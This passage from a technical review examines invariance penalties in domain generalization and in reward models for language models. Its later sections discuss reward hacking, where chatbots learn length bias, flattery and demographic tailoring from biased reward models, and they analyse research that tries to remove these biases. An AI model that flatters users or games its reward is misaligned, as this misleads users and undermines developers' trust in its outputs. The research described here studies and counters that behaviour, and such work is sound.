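| DANN | 85 | 36 | 52 | 57 |
| Conditional DANN | 87 | 37 | 45 | 56 |
| IRM | 85 | 40 | 51 | 59 |
| Upsampling | 87 | 47 | 58 | 64 |
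| Downsampling | 87 | 47 | 61 | 65 |

The penalties changed the average by at most two points, and standard deviations over five runs were often larger. Resampling did much better. Upsampling repeats examples from rare combinations of label and source, and downsampling discards examples from common ones, until label and source are unrelated. With rates of 20% and 80%, downsampling discards 60% of the training data, but it still had the highest average of the eighteen methods. The best method apart from plain resampling was LISA, which blends pairs of training examples, with an average of 62%. Part of its gain may also come from balancing the data.

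Results were similar when the researchers replaced the source with patients' sex, mentions of race in online comments, or the genre of a text. Resampling helped consistently, LISA did about as well, and the other methods gave small, inconsistent gains.

These results are weaker evidence against the theory of invariance than they appear, because the toolkit's causal analysis supports conditional invariance, while its MMD, CORAL and DANN penalties all enforce marginal invariance. With label rates of 20% and 80% in the training domains, exact marginal invariance would force a model to misclassify at least 30% of the training examples.

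The selected models can't have come close to meeting the constraint. On the drug-abuse notes, the MMD model was about 85% accurate even on the worst combination of source and label. With at least that accuracy on every combination, at most 32% of its predictions are positive for one training source and at least 68% for the other. The search evidently selected a model on which the constraint had little effect.

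On the same dataset, the IRM penalty never reached full strength because the selected settings included a warm-up of 3,211 steps, but training lasted only 500. Conditional DANN was the only method designed to enforce the recommended invariance, and it had the lowest average in the table.

The design also suits resampling unusually well. Only the link between source and label changes at test time, resampling removes that link, and the training data contain enough examples of all four combinations. The researchers point out that with hundreds of rare diagnoses instead of two sources, balancing every combination would leave very little data. They didn't test MMD on resampled data. In Makar and colleagues' pneumonia experiment, adding a marginal MMD penalty to reweighted data improved on reweighting alone, so the two approaches may work better together.

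### Domain adaptation and larger models

Unlabelled target data don't reliably make alignment work when the training data contain a strong shortcut. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) tested adaptation methods on Waterbirds, Colored MNIST and CelebA with very few unlabelled target examples. Most existing methods generalised poorly, and some did worse than ERM. The paper attributes the weakness of DANN and MMD to the way they match marginal distributions, which can align backgrounds or colours instead of the features that matter. Its own method, which doesn't reduce the distance between those distributions, beat ERM by 38.9 points on Waterbirds and 49.5 on CelebA, but by only 6.6 on Colored MNIST. These benchmarks contain deliberately strong shortcuts, so gains of that size may not carry over to ordinary data.

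Fewer studies have tested invariance penalties on large pre-trained models, and their results are mixed. MMD helped Cui and colleagues' driving models only in selected layers. SaCRL lost its advantage on PACS when Behnam and Wang fine-tuned the whole network with photographs as the held-out domain.

Scale alone doesn't stop models from relying on shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two vision-language models, with 7 and 11 billion parameters, on questions in which an incidental feature of the image points to the wrong answer. As the share of these questions in the training set rose, accuracy improved on types of shortcut unseen in training but fell on ordinary questions. The experiment used no invariance penalty, so this trade-off can occur without one.

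Some evidence from medical imaging favours removing demographic information from a model's features. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), Yuzhe Yang, Haoran Zhang and colleagues studied models for X-rays, skin images and eye images, with chest X-rays from six datasets. Correcting for demographic shortcuts closed gaps in error rates between patient groups on data like the training data, but those gaps often reappeared at new sites. Models whose features revealed less about patients' demographics tended to be fairer at new sites. However, a model can narrow the gaps between groups without becoming more accurate overall. The finding is also a correlation across many trained models, so another difference between them could explain it.

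### Causal features in tabular data

Penalties on learned features can fail for technical reasons, such as a poor choice of λ. Choosing recorded variables by hand avoids many of these problems. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) compared models trained on the likely causes of an outcome with models trained on every available variable, using 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics.

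For each task, a variable counted as causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects it. A wider "arguably causal" group also included plausible causes and variables that may both influence the outcome and be influenced by it. In the diabetes task, where the domains are racial groups, education and past smoking are causal, and high blood pressure is an effect. Obesity is arguably causal because it raises the risk of diabetes and insulin treatment can also increase weight.

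Nastl and Hardt found that models using all the variables had the best accuracy in new domains on all 16 tasks, allowing for statistical error. Models using only the arguably causal variables came next, and those using only the strictly causal variables came last. The causal models also didn't lose less accuracy than the models using all the variables when tested in a new domain. Adding effects of the outcome to the causes improved accuracy in new domains in all five tasks where Nastl and Hardt could identify such effects.

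On the eight tasks with enough training domains, none of the five causally motivated methods tested, including IRM and REx, improved on ordinary models trained with the arguably causal variables.

The comparison disadvantages the causal models because the strict selection often leaves out most of the useful information. In the hospital-mortality task, it keeps only 5 of 7,491 variables. In 7 of the 16 tasks, the causal models essentially predicted the most common label for everyone. The study therefore shows that selecting only the known causes is a poor strategy for data like these. It couldn't test a model with all the true causes because the data didn't include them all.

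Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, looked more closely at three of the tasks with the largest gaps. Many of the variables classed as causal, such as place of birth and race in the income task, had the least stable relation to the outcome, while many non-causal variables had an almost constant relation to it. Either some variables were misclassified or unrecorded causes were interfering, so the data didn't meet the conditions under which causal predictors should do better.

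They illustrate the point with a simulation:

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise with variance 1.

Here x is the causal feature, r is a set of features treated as non-causal, and s is 1 in training. Suppose b·r has variance 1 and is independent of x. With unlimited training data, a model using both x and r has a squared error of 1 + (1 − s)² in a new domain, and a model using only x has an error of 1 + s².

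| s in the new domain | All features | x alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 | 5 | 2 |

Leaving out r helps only when the relation between r and y weakens by more than half. In the three tasks that Machlanski and colleagues examined, that relation hardly changed.

Hidden causes are another reason to keep non-causal variables. In *When Shifts Happen*, Abbavaram, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues consider an unrecorded cause that affects both the inputs and the label and whose distribution varies between domains. Variables that carry information about this cause can make the relation between features and label more stable, which brings the model closer to predictor invariance. They also make the feature distribution vary more, both overall and within each class. A marginal or conditional penalty would therefore push the model to discard variables that make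 its predictions more reliable.

In one comparison using Nastl and Hardt's groups of variables, switching from causal variables to all variables raised accuracy in new domains from 69.7% to 73.3% for an ordinary neural network trained without a penalty, and from 61.2% to 64.9% for IRM. With all variables, IRM was still 8.4 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network.

### Whether the benchmarks test the claim

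Defenders of invariance can reply that most benchmarks don't penalise models for using spurious features. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) develops this objection. On many benchmarks, models with higher accuracy in the training domains also have higher accuracy in new ones, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". If spurious features were harmful in the new domains, models that relied on them should have higher accuracy in the training domains but lower accuracy in the new ones.

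In Colored MNIST, whether removing colour helps depends on the test domain. A model that classifies perfectly by shape is right 75% of the time. Suppose a model that uses colour is right 85% of the time in training. If colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in the new domain, the colour model is still five points more accurate, so removing colour would hurt. Removing it helps only if the agreement falls below 75%.

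The choice of training domains matters too. Salaudeen and Koyejo added a fourth domain to the standard three, one of which reverses the colours. When colour agreed with the label 70% of the time in the new domain, methods still did far worse in the reversed domain than in a typical one. When the new domain was also mostly reversed, the difference nearly disappeared.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derive conditions under which a shift can expose reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line should disappear under those conditions. Most of the leading benchmarks they audited still have accuracy on the line. They recommend looking for datasets in which an outside event, such as a pandemic, broke an existing association.

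A strong overall correlation can also hide failures in part of the data. Suppose a new model gets 60 more patients right among 700 at a new hospital, but 30 fewer right among the other 300. Its overall accuracy rises by three points, although it is less accurate for the second group. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identifies coherent groups of test examples in widely used benchmarks on which higher accuracy in training domains went with lower accuracy in the new domain. Some of these groups contained more than half of the test set. Because the method looks for examples that reverse the trend, it shows that such failures exist but doesn't measure how often a deployed model will encounter them.

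The objection greatly weakens any argument from DomainBed's averages that spurious features are harmless. It also limits how far Nastl and Hardt's results apply to settings where a shortcut reverses. But it doesn't show that the penalties work. Models that rely on colour do worse on Colored MNIST, yet without test labels IRM was hardly better than ERM there. DeconDTN reverses the label rates, so models that use the source do worse, but the best invariance penalty gained only two points, compared with seven or eight for resampling.

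## Invariance penalties in reward models for language models

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model. People compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one, and the reward model learns to give each response a score that predicts these choices. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring responses. If people tend to choose long or flattering responses, the reward model can learn to reward length or flattery itself, and the chatbot will learn to produce more of it. Collecting more comparisons with the same tendency doesn't help. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including leading ones, and found that biases involving length, flattery and overconfidence persist.

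### The causal reward model

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, treat length and flattery as nuisance factors and add an MMD penalty. They start from the standard preference loss,

−log σ(reward of chosen response − reward of rejected response),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) is the predicted probability that people choose the first response. If the chosen response scores 2 points higher, this probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13.

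They then sort the responses into bins by the nuisance factor Z, such as length, and minimise

preference loss + λ × sum over pairs of bins of MMD(rewards in one bin, rewards in the other).

The aim is counterfactual invariance, meaning that changing only a response's length would not change its reward. They derive the marginal condition, that rewards are independent of Z, from their causal diagram. They also test a conditional version, which applies the penalty separately to chosen and rejected responses, treating the two groups as classes.

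Wang and colleagues tried 10, 20 and 30 bins for length. The penalty is summed over pairs of bins, so the same λ can be almost ten times as strong with 30 bins as with 10.

The penalty has a further weakness because the preference loss depends only on reward differences between responses to the same prompt. Suppose one prompt has responses of 100 and 120 words with rewards 0 and 1, and another has responses of 400 and 500 words with rewards 5 and 6. With one bin for short responses and one for long, the penalty is large. The model can remove it by subtracting 5 from every reward for the second prompt. This leaves the preference loss unchanged, and the longer response to each prompt still gets the higher reward.

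### Flattery and concepts

For the flattery test, Wang and colleagues used prompts in which the user suggests the correct answer but is unsure. They added "Yes, you are right." to the chosen response with 80% probability and to the rejected response with 20% probability. They trained reward models on this data, used each to train a chatbot based on Llama-3 8B, and sampled 50 responses to every test prompt. The table gives the share of prompts for which all 50 responses contained the phrase.

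| Reward model | All 50 responses flattered |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 92.67% |
| Marginal penalty | 62.64% |
| Conditional penalty | 19.78% |

The conditional penalty fits this data because the researchers chose where to insert the phrase based on which response was preferred. The marginal penalty conflicts with correct judgments here, as it did with the artificial suffixes that Veitch and colleagues added to reviews.

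The measure may exaggerate the improvement, since flattery in 49 of 50 responses would not count. If the rate of flattery were the same for every prompt and the samples were independent, a score of 92.67% would correspond to flattery in 99.8% of responses, and 19.78% to 96.8%. The true rates probably vary between prompts, so the actual reduction could be much larger. The test also doesn't cover agreement with false claims, because the user's suggestion is always correct.

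The next test used restaurant reviews from Yelp, film reviews from IMDB and shoe reviews from Amazon. Wang and colleagues filtered the training data so that every positive review involved a particular concept, such as food. The chatbot had to classify each review as positive or negative, with the correct label as the chosen response and the wrong one as the rejected. The table shows their results averaged over three concepts per dataset and over reviews with and without the concept. Bias measures how far the concept pushes predictions towards either label, and zero is best.

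| Reward model | Yelp: accuracy, bias | IMDB: accuracy, bias | Amazon: accuracy, bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 70%, 13.9 | 74%, 18.2 | 63%, 9.9 |
| Marginal penalty | 97%, 3.8 | 88%, 11.7 | 62%, 2.3 |
| Conditional penalty | 98%, 0.6 | 59%, 6.2 | 83%, 1.8 |

Both penalties reduced bias on all three datasets, but their effects on accuracy varied. On IMDB, the conditional penalty cut accuracy by 15 points, while the marginal penalty raised it by 14. On Amazon reviews, the conditional penalty gave the higher accuracy. Wang and colleagues leave explaining this trade-off to future work.

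The difference in causal structure that explains the flattery result doesn't explain this one. Each review supplies one chosen response and one rejected response, so exactly half the responses for every concept are chosen. A reward model that gives every correct label a reward of 1 and every wrong label a reward of 0 satisfies both constraints, even if it uses the concept as a shortcut to get the training labels right, so the penalties don't rule out the shortcut. Wang and colleagues also used different coefficients, from 0.1 to 0.3 for the conditional penalty and from 0.5 to 3 for the marginal one, so the comparison doesn't separate the type of penalty from its strength. Low bias also means little when accuracy is 59%, because random guessing has no bias.

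### Length and demographic bias

To test length bias, Wang and colleagues trained 60 chatbots, one for each combination of the three bin counts, five λ values (0.1, 1, 3, 10 and 100) and four chatbot training settings. They compared these with 56 chatbots trained on an ordinary reward model, many of them with an explicit penalty on length. The causal reward models gave a better trade-off between length and win rate against the starting model. When the researchers ranked 50 responses per prompt by reward, larger values of λ moved shorter responses towards the top. This shows that the penalty reduced the preference for length, but a reward model whose scores did not depend on length would not favour short responses either.

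For demographic bias, they took 35,567 examples from a public dataset of human preferences, all of which mentioned demographic terms. They grouped the terms into 60 bins, one for each combination of four age groups, three genders and five racial groups. They then asked the chatbots to make yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, and measured how much the answers depended on age, gender and race. The average effect was 0.121 with the ordinary reward model, 0.084 with the conditional penalty and 0.058 with the marginal one. Most of the improvement came from questions that indicated race and gender only through a name. On those questions, though, the conditional penalty increased the effect of gender from 0.181 to 0.264. Across the values of λ they tried, the penalty had little effect on general response quality, as judged by GPT-4o.

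### Later tests

Two later papers use the MMD penalty as a baseline. They probably had to reimplement it, since *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) left it out of a comparison on the grounds that the code wasn't public.

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) propose a method called CARD in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*. CARD first learns two sets of features that together can reconstruct the text. It uses an HSIC penalty to make one set independent of the recorded nuisance factor, and then trains the reward model on that set alone. They tested small reward models built on BERT and varied how strongly the shortcut held at test time. On flattery, worst-case accuracy was 47% without a penalty, 54% with Wang and colleagues' MMD penalty and 63% with CARD. On Amazon shoe reviews, the figures were 31%, 34% and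 60%, so the MMD penalty did worse than random scoring, which got 49%.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the penalty on 7-billion-parameter models in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. The nuisance factor was the length of solutions to mathematics problems in one test and a stock opening phrase in the other. They added the phrase to 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected responses in training, and to 30% of each at test time. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each reward model scored the better response higher, on familiar and new datasets.

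| Reward model | Length: familiar, new | Phrase: familiar, new |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 67.9, 83.0 | 59.2, 53.9 |
| MMD penalty | 69.3, 83.6 | 67.1, 57.9 |
| CausalRM | 70.1, 85.6 | 70.6, 61.2 |

The penalty helped much more with the artificial opening phrase than with length. CausalRM, their own method, doesn't require the developer to name the nuisance factor in advance. It divides the features into a "causal" part, which determines the reward, and a "non-causal" part, which is trained so that an adversary can't use it to predict people's choices. It's not obvious why this removes shortcuts, because the opening phrase does predict people's choices in the training data. The adversarial loss should therefore push the phrase out of the non-causal part, and a loss for reconstructing all the features should then push it into the causal part. The gain may come from other parts of the method,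 such as a limit on how much information the causal part can hold.

### Transferring preferences between domains

Reward models can also use invariance for its original purpose, transfer to a domain without labels. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, train on human preferences from a source domain and unlabelled responses from a target domain. Their method, DIAL, adds a critic that estimates the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of features. This is the least average distance the features must move to turn one distribution into the other. The critic plays the same role as DANN's discriminator, and the language model learns to reduce the distance.

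They tested DIAL in four settings, using a language model with 2 billion parameters:

- From English to Korean, Thai and Chinese, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 66.1%. In one of the nine cases, Chinese answers to simple science questions and the like, it fell from 68% to 67%, but ordinary training already matched a model trained on target labels there.
- From formal rewrites of Reddit posts to the noisy originals, accuracy rose from 67.1% to 70.3%.
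- With only 10 labelled safety examples and 130,000 unlabelled ones, it rose from 84.5% to 92.0%.
- From fragments of student essays to whole essays, the rank correlation with human scores rose from 0.508 to 0.556. A simpler method, which also trained the model to generate the chosen responses, reached 0.562. Training on target labels gave 0.855.

Their theorem bounds the target error by the source error plus a multiple of the Wasserstein distance. It has no counterpart to λ* in the Ben-David bound, because it assumes that one true reward function applies in both domains. As in Zhao and colleagues' counterexample, a rule that uses the inputs can be correct in both domains even when no rule that uses the aligned features is. Wu and Choudhury give the example of finding the odd one out in a set. If the source sets contain fruit and one vegetable, and the target sets contain vegetables and one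 fruit, the model can align the features while learning to reward anything that isn't fruit, which would make it wrong about every target set.

They also use DIAL while training a chatbot, whose responses gradually drift away from those that people compared. After each pass through the data, they treat the chatbot's latest responses as the target domain and realign the reward model. On a test of when to refuse potentially harmful requests, the chatbot improved faster than with a fixed reward model. Realignment could become harder as the chatbot improves, because people preferred only half the responses in the source data. If 90% of the chatbot's responses were good, exact alignment would hide part of the improvement, as it did for clinics with different illness rates.

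### When invariance is the wrong aim

If longer responses to requests for instructions are more often complete, a marginal penalty on length again conflicts with correct judgments. The conditional penalty would allow long responses to score higher on average if people always chose the complete response. But neither penalty accounts for the prompt, and a request for a detailed plan needs a longer answer than a request for one word.

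Efforts to remove length bias can also go too far. For school mathematics problems, Fein and colleagues compared a wrong answer with two correct ones, a concise version averaging 171 words and a verbose version averaging 477. An older reward model favoured the verbose answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to discourage verbosity, sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a verbose correct one. Fein and colleagues therefore aim to make rewards independent of length only among responses with the same correctness, not across all responses.

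Their remedy needs no retraining. They subtract the average features of concise correct answers from those of verbose correct answers to get a direction associated with length, then remove that direction from the features before computing the reward. This narrowed the gap between concise and verbose answers without lowering accuracy. The method was much less effective for flattery, which a single direction doesn't capture well.

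*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) makes invariance depend on the prompt. It pairs two answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. If the reward model has learned to favour bullet points, these ties train it to give bullet points no credit in an irrelevant answer, but it can still reward them in a relevant one.

Demographic information is sometimes relevant too. Advice on cancer screening, for example, should depend on the patient's age. One question template in Wang and colleagues' discrimination test is whether a patient of a given age, race and gender should get priority for a kidney transplant. Age can affect how much a patient would benefit, so reducing its effect on the answer isn't always an improvement. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) replaces the fixed λ with constraints on differences between demographic groups, but someone still has to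 decide which differences are unfair.

### Equalising rewards only where demographics are irrelevant

Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, make that decision separately for each prompt. They built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they mention a black or white person, or a woman or a man. A language model labelled the pairs under a policy developed with domain experts:

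- 1,737 pairs are invariant, such as requests for cooking instructions, and should get equivalent answers.
- 379 are dependent, such as requests for notable female or male filmmakers.
- 466 are agnostic, such as requests for advice before a blind date, where either approach is acceptable.

Unlike Wang and colleagues, they leave the reward model unchanged and alter how the chatbot learns from it. They found that their reward model scored identical responses about 0.24 points higher when the prompt mentioned a white person or a man. This difference has no effect in their training method, which compares only responses to the same prompt. But the reward model also scored responses higher when they were paired with the prompt the chatbot had written them for, by 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender. Ordinary training therefore rewards the chatbot for tailoring its answers to race and gender.

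Their main method compares both sets of responses under the same prompt. Suppose that, under a woman's prompt, the chatbot's answers to her have an average reward of 12, and its answers to a man, after a program swaps words such as "he" and "she", have an average of 11. The gap is then 1. If the gap under the man's prompt is 0.8, the penalty is ½ × 1² + ½ × 0.8² = 0.82. Any constant that the reward model adds for one prompt cancels out of the gap. The method matches only average rewards, as an MMD with an inner-product kernel would, so answers with different content can still have no penalty.

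Demir and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the invariant pairs and asked three other language models to judge its open-ended answers. Ordinary training made the answers more helpful but less even-handed, with the lowest scores on all four of the judges' criteria. The new method had the highest overall score and a similar gain in helpfulness. A stricter alternative, which penalised differences in the probability of each next word, did well on yes-or-no questions but poorly on open-ended ones. A chatbot trained with this penalty filled its answer about the role of a "female change management executive" with advice on gender inclusion that was missing from its answer about the male equivalent.

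In a second experiment, the researchers trained on invariant, dependent and demographic-free prompts together and applied the new objective only to the invariant pairs. Answers to dependent prompts stayed close to their starting quality, whereas they got worse under ordinary training. But the model answered fewer multiple-choice questions correctly when the right answer required treating groups differently. Its demographic gap on yes-or-no decisions also grew as large as it did under ordinary training.

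The judges' scores are noisy, and agreement between the three models is only fair after correcting for chance. Demir and colleagues also acknowledge that the labels are contestable because they depend on moral judgments about when race or gender should change an answer.
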